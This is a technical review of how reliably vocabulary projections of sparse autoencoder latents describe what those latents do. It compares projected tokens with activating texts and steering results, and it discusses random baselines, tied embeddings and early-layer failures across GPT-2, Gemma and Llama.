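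Common words and punctuation can take up all the top positions. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applies the logit lens to vectors that represent whole texts. In one example, a Llama model's top six tokens were "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark, "in" and "that". After the paper's method filtered the vector, the top six included "activations" and "representations".

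Very short vectors cause a similar problem. *Backward Lens* (2024), which projects gradients onto the vocabulary, notes that near-zero vectors give much the same tokens as the zero vector. In GPT-2, the final norm turns a zero vector into the norm's bias, so the resulting tokens reflect that bias rather than the vector. Rescaling the vectors before projecting them reduced the problem. The problem should seldom affect SAEs whose decoder vectors all have length 1.

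Tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training text can also create false patterns. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), the output vectors of such tokens tend to share a direction, which lets the model give all of them very low logits. If a latent's decoder vector points partly along this direction, these tokens can appear together at one end of its list and look like a theme.

They can also distort the statistics. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a single token 20 standard deviations from the mean adds about 3 to the kurtosis, roughly doubling the value for a normal distribution. When Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) searched for directions with high kurtosis in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the search frequently converged on under-trained tokens with extreme norms, so they excluded the known ones in advance.

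Word fragments are hard to judge by eye. The suppressed tokens of the "concept" latent, such as "cffff" and "ieri", have no shared meaning, but none of the five begins with a space. The chance of that with five tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary is about 1 in 200. We can't tell from the list alone whether this is a weak version of the pattern in latent 4467 or only a result of fragments tending to have longer rows.

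Readers also find themes where there are none, as annotators did with random vectors in the study by Geva and colleagues. A language model asked for a description may do the same, since its task is to produce one. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nevertheless treats a latent's top tokens as a faithful explanation of its role.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a test that can show when a theme seen in the top tokens is imaginary. They steered a model with the described latent and with two others chosen at random, then asked a language model which of the three sets of generated text matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on the vocabulary projection succeeded 56.5% of the time. The token lists clearly carry information about the output, but many descriptions still failed.

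### Random directions as a baseline

No published study appears to compare the token lists of SAE decoder vectors with those of random directions. Geva and colleagues made that comparison only for neurons. Other studies use related controls to answer different questions.

The natural control would be to project many random vectors of the same length through the same unembedding. If all the unembedding's rows had the same length and were unrelated to one another, the scores of a random vector would follow a normal distribution. The highest of GPT-2's 50,257 scores would then be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest about as far below it.

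The lowest scores for the "concept" latent look much like noise. The lowest is −0.73. If this is just the edge of a normal distribution centred on zero, the standard deviation is about 0.17, and the next four scores should fall between about −0.69 and −0.65. They actually run from −0.67 to −0.62, which is close. By the same rough estimate, the score of 1.65 for "ually" is more than nine standard deviations above the mean, which would almost never happen by chance.

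In a real unembedding matrix, differences in row length raise the kurtosis of the token scores even for random directions. Related tokens also have similar rows, so they appear together among the top scores. This probably explains some of the concepts that annotators found in random vectors. High kurtosis or coherence among the top ten tokens is therefore convincing only if it exceeds what random vectors give in the same model.

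There is some evidence that kurtosis tracks meaning in neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier research had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. In a newer OLMo model, the median excess kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on. Training therefore creates the heavy tails, but we can't tell from this how much comes from the neurons and how much from the unembedding, since both start out random.

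Other latents from the same dictionary make a useful second control. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of using SAEs to suppress personal information, first steers with random directions. It points out that a random direction is almost at right angles to the activations a model normally produces, so it may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the latent under study. For each latent, the paper therefore also steers with 20 other randomly chosen decoder vectors, at the same strength and positions.

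Comparing a latent's top tokens with those of random directions would show whether a theme is stronger than chance, and comparing them with those of other latents would show whether the theme is specific to that latent. Neither comparison would necessarily give a sharp boundary. Liu and Deng found that their measures of how well the top tokens fit together varied continuously, with no natural cutoff.

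### Discounting tokens that many latents promote

In their survey, Shu and colleagues describe a mutual-information method meant to correct for recurring tokens. The ordinary projection shows which tokens score high for a given latent. This method also takes into account how strongly each token points to that latent instead of the others.

The method applies two softmaxes to the same table of scores. The softmax over the vocabulary gives p(token | latent), and the one over the dictionary of latents gives p(latent | token). In a dictionary of three latents, if "the" scores 3 for each latent, then p(latent | "the") is 33% for each. If "tea" scores 2 for latent A and 0 for the other two, then p(A | "tea") is 79%. The ordinary projection ranks "the" above "tea" for latent A, but "tea" better distinguishes A from the other latents.

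The survey's formula chooses the tokens with the largest values of

p(token | latent) × log p(latent | token)

Taken literally, this can rank a token with almost no probability first. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the best possible value is zero, and such a token comes very close to it. In the example, "the" gets −0.80 and "tea" gets −0.06. If the vocabulary also contained "bolt", with a score of −5 for latent A and 0 for the others, it would get −0.001 and rank first. A usable version has to limit the choice to tokens that already score fairly high, or recompute the probabilities within the chosen set.

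The discount can also remove real information. Large dictionaries often contain several latents for closely related concepts, and a token that all of them promote would lose weight in each latent's scores. The discounted scores therefore depend on which other latents the SAE has learned.

### Explaining scores by shared features

*Sparse Readout Prism* starts from the unembedding instead of the latents. An ordinary score treats each token as a single unit, although " bug" can mean an insect or a software fault, and near-synonyms or translations have separate rows. The method trains a second sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves, so that each row becomes a combination of a limited number of shared features:

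wₜ = m + Σᵢ zₜᵢ qᵢ + rₜ

Here wₜ is the row for token t, m is the average row, qᵢ is the direction of a shared feature, zₜᵢ is the amount of that feature in the row, and rₜ is the part the dictionary does not reconstruct. The token's score is the dot product of its row with a vector, so it is the sum of each part's dot product with that vector. The contribution of m is the same for every token, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

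In the crash report example, the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The shared features account for 20.43 of that difference and the remainder for −0.06. The largest contributions come from features about software defects, which a reader given only a list of tokens would have to infer.

Some scores do not break down cleanly into features. In tests on six models, the features reproduced 72% to 81% of score differences with the correct sign and an error below half of the true value, compared with 58% to 67% for the best simpler method on each model. For Gemma 4 E2B, which was not among the six, replacing the unembedding with its reconstruction preserved the model's top token in only 33% of cases.

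The features also depend on the dictionary's size and random seed. On Qwen3.5-2B, a newly trained dictionary recovered 72% to 75% of the related tokens that two earlier dictionaries had agreed on, compared with 43% to 49% for grouping tokens by their nearest neighbours. Two dictionaries can still divide the same score differently, so a named feature is not the only possible explanation of that score.

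The paper's main experiments apply the method to a model's hidden states, not to SAE decoder vectors, but the score wₜ · d for a decoder vector d splits in the same way. A latent that promotes "freezer", "cold" and "ice" might show a single large contribution from a feature that the three tokens' rows share. However, some feature will make the largest contribution for a random vector too, so the method would need the same random baseline as an ordinary list of tokens.

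## When do the promoted tokens agree with the texts that activate a latent?

A latent's promoted tokens can differ clearly from chance and still seem unrelated to its activating examples, partly because the two describe different positions in the text. The activating examples show which tokens the latent responds to, and the promoted tokens are those it makes more likely at the next position, so both can be accurate even if they have no words in common.

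A latent that responds to "concept" might promote " concept" itself, an ending such as "ually", or other words from the same subject. The GPT-2 latent described earlier does the first two. For other latents, the promoted tokens may be related to the activating texts through the structure of the text. For example, a latent might be active on every token inside a pair of brackets and promote ")". Its activating examples could come from any subject, and none of their words would resemble a bracket. The promoted token would still agree with the texts, because a writer who opens a bracket has to close it.

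It therefore helps to compare the promoted tokens with both the token on which the latent is active and the token that comes next. A match with the next token is better evidence that the latent helps the model predict text, since words seldom follow themselves. The suppressed tokens can also fit the context. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found suppression neurons that are most active just before the tokens they suppress.

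### A model with no later layers

The simplest place to look for agreement is the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. Its latents have no indirect effects on the output, so the projection leaves out little except the exact behaviour of the final norm.

Their first detailed example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. When the latent's decoder vector is projected onto the vocabulary, most tokens score near zero, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and pieces of characters scores much higher.

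A strict comparison of tokens can miss a good match. The model's tokeniser splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The latent is typically active only on the second of these, and the tokens it promotes most include the two that often come first, which would start the next character.

When the team ablated the latent on real text, the Arabic tokens became less likely. The only tokens the latent had made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. This experiment was needed even in a one-layer model, because Bricken and colleagues list three ways the projected scores could exaggerate a latent's role. The scores might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the latent might be active only where other latents make the same tokens very unlikely, or the linear approximation of the norm might be poor. The ablations gave no sign of these problems.

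The researchers also trained a second model on the same data from a different random start and found a matching latent, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The two latents' token scores agreed less well overall, because the many scores near zero were mostly unrelated between the models, but the Arabic tokens stood out in both. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the scores near zero are interference from other latents that share the same space. If so, only the tokens with scores far from zero are very useful for working out what the latent does.

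The agreement is persuasive because the SAE learned from activations alone, so nothing forced the latent's effects to match the texts that activate it. The Arabic latent is a favourable case, though, because the team chose its detailed examples partly for having contexts that were easy to define.

In a comment on the study, nostalgebraist argued that it is better to start from the output side when trying to understand such latents. Apart from the norm, the output of the last MLP block is just a change to the logits, so an SAE trained on this block's activations finds directions of logit change that the model uses rarely but strongly. On this view, a latent is active wherever the model has to move the logits in its direction, and the activating texts share whatever makes that change useful.

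One latent in the study responds to the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. Bricken and colleagues had not expected to find hundreds of separate latents for "the", but the tokens this one promotes help explain why it is so specific. They include " magnetic", " coupling" and " scattering", which often follow "the" in physics papers. From a quick look, nostalgebraist found that the latent is also sometimes active on "each" and "with" in similar passages. This fits the promoted tokens, because "each" and "with" can come before the same words.

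The argument depends on the block being the last one. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, it must fail somewhere in a deep network, because inner blocks also work by changing what later blocks do. Token scores might be readable for only some of the latents in those blocks.

### Describing a latent from its inputs or its outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the activating texts with the promoted tokens in larger models. They tested three ways of giving GPT-4o mini evidence for writing a short description of a latent.

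- Activating examples: the model sees texts on which the latent is strongly active.
- Vocabulary projection: it sees the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- TokenChange: it sees the tokens whose logits change most when the latent is steered. The researchers ran 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, held the latent at a high value, and averaged the change in every token's logit over all positions.

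TokenChange therefore measures the total effect, whereas the projection gives only the direct effect.

Each description then went through the two tests described earlier. The input test checks whether sentences written to fit the description activate the latent more than unrelated sentences do. The output test checks whether a language model can use the description to tell the latent's steered text from that of two random latents, where random guessing would be right one time in three. For each latent, the steered model continued three short prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths (two positive and two negative), which gave 12 texts.

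Steering strength affects what this test can show. The team set the strength by how far it shifted the model's next-token probabilities, so that different latents had effects of similar size. At higher settings the text became incoherent, and one latent for buying and selling produced little but the word "purchase".

The sample contained 40 latents per layer from each SAE and MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with margins of error of about 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points.

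| Model and site | Input test: examples | Input test: projection | Input test: TokenChange | Output test: examples | Output test: projection | Output test: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
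| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

Activating examples gave the best result on the input test in every row. On the output test, the projection beat them in four rows and did worse in three. Its lead was clearly larger than the margins of error in two rows, the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and the Llama neurons, and it was clearly behind for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. TokenChange beat activating examples in six of the seven rows, although by only 0.2 points in one of them. These results are more mixed than Gur-Arieh and colleagues' summary, which says that both output-based methods beat activating examples on the output test across all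 models and sites.

The input scores for SAE latents and neurons are not directly comparable. A latent is inactive on most text, so if its description is wrong, its activation will often be zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure. A score of 20% can therefore be well above what an irrelevant description would get. Neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so an irrelevant description of a neuron should pass about half the time. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the neurons' scores and the latents' scores.

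Tied embeddings may explain one pattern in the input scores. In Gemma 2 and GPT-2, which have tied embeddings, the projection predicted the activating texts much better for residual-stream latents than for MLP latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the two scores were about equal. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct whatever the stream still holds of the current token, and with tied embeddings the projection will tend to show that token. Some of the agreement in Gemma and GPT-2 may therefore reflect the current token rather than what the latents predict. But three models are too few to settle this, and Llama's residual-stream latents also scored unusually low with activating examples.

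Six graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 Gemma latents broadly confirmed the results. They preferred activating examples for the input side and the projection for the output side, though the projection did slightly worse on the output side than in the automated test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this may be because people find it hard to notice small changes spread over many texts.

### Combining the two sides

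Since the two kinds of evidence describe different things, the researchers tried combining them, either by giving the language model all the raw evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions end to end.

For residual-stream latents in Gemma, the raw combination scored 66.6% on the input test, ten points more than activating examples alone. The joined descriptions scored 66.9% on the output test, ten points more than the projection alone. The raw combination beat all three single methods on the input test in every row of the table, and the joined descriptions beat them on the output test in five of the seven rows.

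A dashboard label written from both the activating examples and the projected tokens does not necessarily describe both what activates the latent and which tokens it promotes. When the language model received only these two inputs for Gemma's residual-stream latents, its descriptions scored 52% on the output test, below the 56.5% for the projected tokens alone. The model may have given the activating examples more weight when it wrote a single short description.

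TokenChange takes little compute for one latent, since it needs only about 1,000 tokens of text, but the published estimate understates the compute needed for a whole model. The paper estimates 9.9 × 10¹³ operations for every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B, which is less than its figure for the projection. On the paper's own assumptions, that is enough to run about 8,000 tokens. Steering each of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons separately would take about 250 million tokens, nearly 80 times as many as the search for activating examples. For a whole dictionary, the projection therefore takes much less compute than TokenChange.

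### How the two descriptions differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, half from MLP blocks and half from the residual stream, and sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation | Share | Description from activating examples | Description from the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and drama | Genres of storytelling, especially drama, horror and suspense |
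| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

"Composition" means that the two descriptions cover different parts of one role. The latent in the table is active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "week", "day" and "year". According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the research team's blog version of the paper, the latent responds to events and promotes words for their timing, as in "election year" or "inauguration day". The paper's opening example is a latent that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes the idea of war. Either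 description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

"Abstraction" means the projected tokens suggest a broader concept than the activating examples do. The descriptions were on the same subject for 64% of the latents, if similar and abstract pairs both count as matches. Another 23% had descriptions that differed but made sense together.

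These shares probably overstate how often the promoted tokens and activating texts agree. The analysis covered descriptions that had passed both the input and output tests, so it left out many cases in which the projection was misleading or the language model had misread the evidence. In the larger sample, only 21% of the projection's descriptions of Gemma's MLP latents passed the input test. The sample of 100 is also small. With 13 pairs in the "different" group, the true share among comparable latents could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

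### Activating latents that seemed dead

If promoted tokens often resemble the input that activates a latent, they should help researchers find such input when none is known. Researchers call a latent "dead" if it never activates on the text they have collected. In some of the Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of latents are dead. The collection may lack text that would activate them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that appeared dead in Neuronpedia's data. For each one, they had a language model write 150 sentences based on the descriptions from the projection and TokenChange, and they built 1,450 sequences from the promoted and suppressed tokens that the two methods picked out. They counted a latent as revived if any of these 1,600 texts activated it.

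The texts revived 62% of the residual-stream latents (491) and 9.1% of the MLP latents (85). In 73% of the revived cases, the successful text contained only a single token from the lists, preceded by the marker that opens every text. For one revived latent, in layer 23, the promoted tokens were about games and players. The latent activated on a line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives, and steering with it made the model write about games.

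The experiment shows that many supposedly dead latents can activate, but it is weaker evidence that the promoted tokens were responsible. With 1,600 attempts per latent, some would probably succeed by chance, and the paper does not compare the results with those from the same number of randomly chosen tokens. A single token straight after the opening marker is also unlike ordinary text, so a latent revived this way might still play no part when the model processes ordinary text.

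### Latents that follow the input and latents that drive the output

Language models wrote the descriptions in these tests and added errors of their own. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov compare the tokens directly instead. They give each latent two scores, both based on the top 20 tokens in its projection.

The input score measures how often the latent is active on its own promoted tokens. The researchers took 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the latent and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the latent's top 20 promoted tokens.

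The output score measures whether steering makes the promoted tokens more likely. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered with the latent at a high strength. They then found the token from the top 20 that the model ranked highest and computed

P = (1 − r / V) · p

Here r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the first factor is close to 1 for any high-ranked token, so an output score of 0.8 means that one of the 20 tokens has taken about 80% of the probability.

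The scores come from 100 latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Latents in the layers between mostly scored low on both. Very few latents scored high on both, though the paper does not give a count.

Two latents in Gemma 2 2B show the difference. One in layer 8 promotes the tokens " primary", " Primary" and "PRIMARY". Its input score is 0.82, so by the usual standard its promoted tokens agree almost perfectly with the texts that activate it. Its output score is only about 0.000005, and strong steering makes the model repeat the word "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The promoted tokens are forms of the word that the latent represents, rather than the word it makes the model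 produce. The other latent, in layer 22, promotes forms of "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

The "primary" latent promotes the same token that activates it. This match is good evidence that the latent responds to "primary", but poor evidence that it makes the model say "primary". In the first half of these models, matches between identical tokens usually go with a weak direct effect on the promoted tokens, which is part of a wider problem with projections from early layers.

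A latent can also have a low input score and still play a sensible role. The "hair" latent would get an input score of 0 if it activated on words that often come before "hair", such as "blonde" or "her". The score counts only identical tokens, so it would not reflect the link between "election" and "year", or between the inside of a bracket and its end.

For the few latents that scored high on both measures, the highest tokens in the list reflect what the latent responds to, and steering produces lower-ranked tokens that often follow them. The top tokens for a latent in layer 18 are forms of "contact", with " lenses" further down, and steering makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another latent's list begins with forms of "mission" and includes " statement" near the middle, and steering produces "statement". Reading only the top five or ten tokens would miss the part of the list that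 predicts the output.

### Choosing latents for steering

The output score is useful for steering a model towards a concept, because a latent that responds to the concept helps only if it also makes the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* tested this on AxBench, a benchmark where a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

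Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave average ratings of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The paper describes this as a two- to threefold gain over the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench originally reported for SAEs. When Arad and colleagues ran the benchmark without the filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering improved their ratings by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07 at both layers.

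They also measured how often steered text contained the latent's top 20 tokens. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only latents with output scores above 0.9. Filtering at random made no difference. This increase is less surprising, since the filter and the measure both depend on the model producing the same 20 tokens.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, proposed a selection rule that does not use the promoted tokens. Their measure, Δ Token Confidence, is the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token when a latent is amplified on a neutral prompt. They define confidence as the negative logarithm of that token's probability. If amplification raises the top token's probability from 20% to 60%, for example, the value falls by about 1.1. The rule favours latents that change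 this value a lot in either direction.

They tried the rule on 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, using the same 0 to 2 scale.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but the averages in the table imply about 30%. The higher figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the new rule raised the unfiltered ratings by 128% on average, about 53 points more than the output score's 75%. The gain may also be somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tested several subsets for each SAE, some with only one latent in each direction, and kept the best.

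The target concept for each latent was a description that a language model had written from activating examples, so a high rating required the latent's effect on the output to match what activates it. The unfiltered ratings averaged 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so steering with a typical latent from the middle of these models rarely produced fluent, relevant text about the concept in its label.

Better descriptions of the activating texts did not help much with steering either. Wang and colleagues scored how well each SAE's descriptions predicted where its latents would be active, and compared this score with the SAE's average steering rating. The rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the SAEs in the same order. The description scores had about zero correlation with the gain from selecting latents.

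### What a match or a mismatch shows

A match between a latent's promoted tokens and the texts that activate it should raise confidence in the latent's label, and should raise it more when a wrong label is less likely to match. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and that right labels match the promoted tokens 60% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. A match then raises the chance to 86%, but a mismatch lowers it only to 31%, because right labels also often fail to match. These rates are only illustrative, but the manual sort supports the point that right labels often fail to match, since many latents had good descriptions of both their promoted tokens and their activating texts, but the two descriptions were not similar.

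If wrong labels match the promoted tokens 50% of the time, a match raises the chance that a label is right only from 50% to 55%. Wrong labels could match that often if the language model that wrote them had already seen the promoted tokens, or if their themes are so broad, such as "technical terms", that most token lists would fit.

The token list may disagree with the activating texts for three main reasons. The latent may respond to one thing and promote another, like the latent that links events to dates. The projection may be misleading, listing tokens that the latent does not promote. Or the list and the texts may both be fine, but one of them may be poorly described.

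Poor descriptions are common enough to rule out first. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* attributes many overly narrow or overly broad labels to pipelines that show a language model only the strongest activating examples. Also showing the model weaker activations and similar texts that do not activate the latent would help correct these labels. Descriptions of the projected tokens can be poor too. In the manual sort, the projection's description of one "different" latent was about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation, whereas the description from TokenChange centred on the word "general". The first description may have built a theme from forms of a single word. Reading the tokens would be a more reliable way to check this than comparing the two descriptions.

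If the descriptions hold up, the next step is to check which tokens follow each activation. If the latent has a two-part role, the promoted tokens should come next more often than they do in general text. This check needs only the activating examples, not an experiment on the model. It can miss a latent whose effect comes several tokens later.

Steering and ablation can test whether the projection correctly describes a latent's effect on the output. If steering raises the promoted tokens, the list describes the output correctly, and the mismatch probably arises because the latent detects one thing and promotes another. If other tokens rise instead, as "school" did for the "primary" latent, the list is misleading about the output, even if it describes the input correctly. TokenChange lists all the tokens that rise, so it can also suggest a better description.

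| Explanation | Label passes the input test | Promoted tokens often come next | Steering raises the promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading projection | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Poor description of the examples | No | Either | Usually yes |

More than one explanation can apply to the same latent, and experimental results can be ambiguous. A latent may have no visible effect on a neutral prompt but a strong effect in contexts where it is normally active. Strong steering can also push a latent far beyond its usual range and produce effects that never occur in ordinary use. Ablating the latent on its own activating examples avoids both problems, because it removes an activation of normal strength in a context where the latent normally occurs.

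## Why is the projection weak or misleading for latents in early layers?

In early layers, a latent's vocabulary projection can fail in two ways. The list of tokens may be incoherent, as the logit lens's output sometimes is for GPT-2's first layers. Or the list may be coherent but describe the input instead of the output. For example, the layer 8 latent in Gemma 2 2B promotes forms of "primary" in its projection, but steering with it makes the model write "school". This second failure is harder to notice because the list looks just like a successful reading.

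### How tied embeddings make an input look like an output

In early layers, the residual stream still holds much of the current token's embedding, so some latents will have decoder vectors close to the embedding of a single token. Such a latent indicates that the token is present, and later blocks can use that information in many ways.

Suppose a latent's decoder vector is exactly the embedding of " New". In a model with tied embeddings, the projection scores each token by the dot product of its embedding with that of " New". The score for " New" itself is the squared length of its embedding, which is usually the highest score, even though " New" rarely follows itself in text.

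In a model with tied embeddings, the projection also cannot show that " York" often follows " New". A dot product is the same in either order, so " York" gets the same score from a latent for " New" as " New" gets from a latent for " York", even after multiplying by the final norm's gain. But "New York" is far more common than "York New", so the model's attention and MLP blocks have to produce this kind of prediction.

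The tokens ranked just below " New" will probably be other forms of the same word. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found that some tokens are each the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, mostly variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". A latent that only represents its input can therefore produce a very coherent list.

In a model with separate input and output matrices, the latent's score for " New" is the dot product of that token's input embedding with its output row, and training doesn't require the two to be alike. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared these vectors in two untied models. The average cosine similarity between a token's input and output vectors was 0.012 in the July 2024 version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B, about what unrelated vectors would have. A latent that records " New"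 would therefore give " New" an ordinary score, and the top of its list would be a jumble rather than the misleading list that a tied model can produce.

A tied matrix, which serves as both the embedding and the unembedding, is shaped more by its output role than by its input role. Lopardo and colleagues compared the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B with both matrices of the untied version, after fitting a linear map between each pair. It resembled the output matrix (cosine similarity 0.72) more than the input matrix (0.53). Early in training, about 70% of the gradient reaching the tied matrix came from its use as an output. Latents in the early layers of such a model reconstruct input vectors that training has shaped mainly for prediction, so these latents are especially easy to mistake for predictions.

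### How coherence changes with depth

Liu and Deng measured how often the projection gives a coherent list in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They narrowed 23 candidate statistics to three that overlapped only moderately.

- Levenshtein similarity compares the spellings of the top ten tokens. For each pair, it divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other by the length of the longer token, and subtracts the result from 1. "http" and "https" score 0.8, and "coffee" and "drinks" score 0.
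- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens, averaged over all pairs.
- Top-100 entropy is low when a few of the 100 highest-scoring tokens stand out from the rest.

None of these statistics has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng took the median of each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model (layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B, 27 in Gemma 2 9B and 20 in Llama) and used it as the cutoff for every layer. A latent passes only if it meets all three cutoffs. They then repeated the analysis with the encoder vector and the embedding matrix, which indicate the tokens that activate a latent, but set the cutoffs at an early layer.

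On average, 24.01% of latents passed in Gemma's 2B model and 25.62% in its 9B model. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The encoder reading gave a similar curve, as expected when both readings use the same matrix and the SAEs' encoder and decoder vectors are much alike.

In Llama, which has separate matrices, the two readings differed. The share of latents with a coherent decoder reading rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The encoder reading was very often coherent in the first layers but almost never after the first third of the model. The two shares were equal at about layer 11 of 32, where both were below 1%.

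Latents that record the current token would produce the left side of Gemma's U. The statistics cannot distinguish these latents from ones that predict a word, and two of the statistics give high scores to lists of variants of one word. They also miss many meaningful lists. A latent that promotes "week", "day" and "year" would score badly on spelling, so a low pass rate does not show that the lists that fail are nonsense.

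The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Moving all three cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of strictness cut the average for Gemma 2 9B from 50.5% to 10.0%. The shape of the curve is much more reliable, since for the decoder reading the ranking of layers by pass rate barely changed across that range, with correlations of at least 0.95 in all three models.

Liu and Deng also used Llama 3 70B to classify whether the top five tokens of selected latents shared one meaning. Its classifications agreed closely with the statistical tests, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample probably made agreement easier, because it included only latents that had passed all three tests or failed all three. For Llama's decoder lists, the sample also came entirely from layers 16 to 30.

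### What the ablation check can show

A coherent list may still have little to do with the output. Liu and Deng's ablations, described earlier, were meant to check this. They compared 100 passing latents in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama with latents that had failed all three tests. Removing the passing latent changed the logit of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

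Even at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, the median change was larger for passing latents (1.36) than for the comparison latents (0.04). The change was larger at layer 5 than at layers 10, 15 or 20. This seems to suggest that the early lists do describe the output.

The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. It measures the total effect, so the change may come from later blocks that read the latent, and it uses only the one text that activates each latent most strongly. It also ignores the sign of the change, so a latent counts as a success even if removing it makes its "promoted" token more likely. The test always uses the passing latent's own token, so a latent that records " New", whatever its role, would probably change the logit of " New" more than an unrelated latent would. The Llama tests began at layer 16, so they did not cover the incoherent lists from early layers.

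### Is tying really the cause?

Gemma and Llama differ in much more than their embeddings. Their developers trained them on different data with different tokenisers. Their SAEs come from different collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents per layer and different training methods. The agreement between the two Gemma models suggests that size is not the main factor, but it doesn't show whether the cause is tying or something else the two models share. Llama's two curves alone don't show this either, because Liu and Deng changed both the vector and the matrix from one curve to the other.

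A cleaner comparison would keep the decoder vector and change only the matrix. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They compared the decoder vectors of Llama Scope latents with Llama's input embeddings and selected the latents whose vectors pointed clearly at one token. Their rule allowed at most about 328 latents per layer, or 1%. Each of the first five layers had between 280 and 328, while layer 10 had 28. In layer 1, the median cosine similarity between the selected decoder vectors and their tokens' embeddings was 0.65.

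So some of Llama's early latents write the embedding-matrix directions of single tokens. In a model with tied embeddings, the ordinary projection would list those tokens. This supports the tied-embedding explanation without relying on a comparison between two models. But these latents make up at most 1% of a layer, so they cannot account for the whole left side of Gemma's U-shaped curve.

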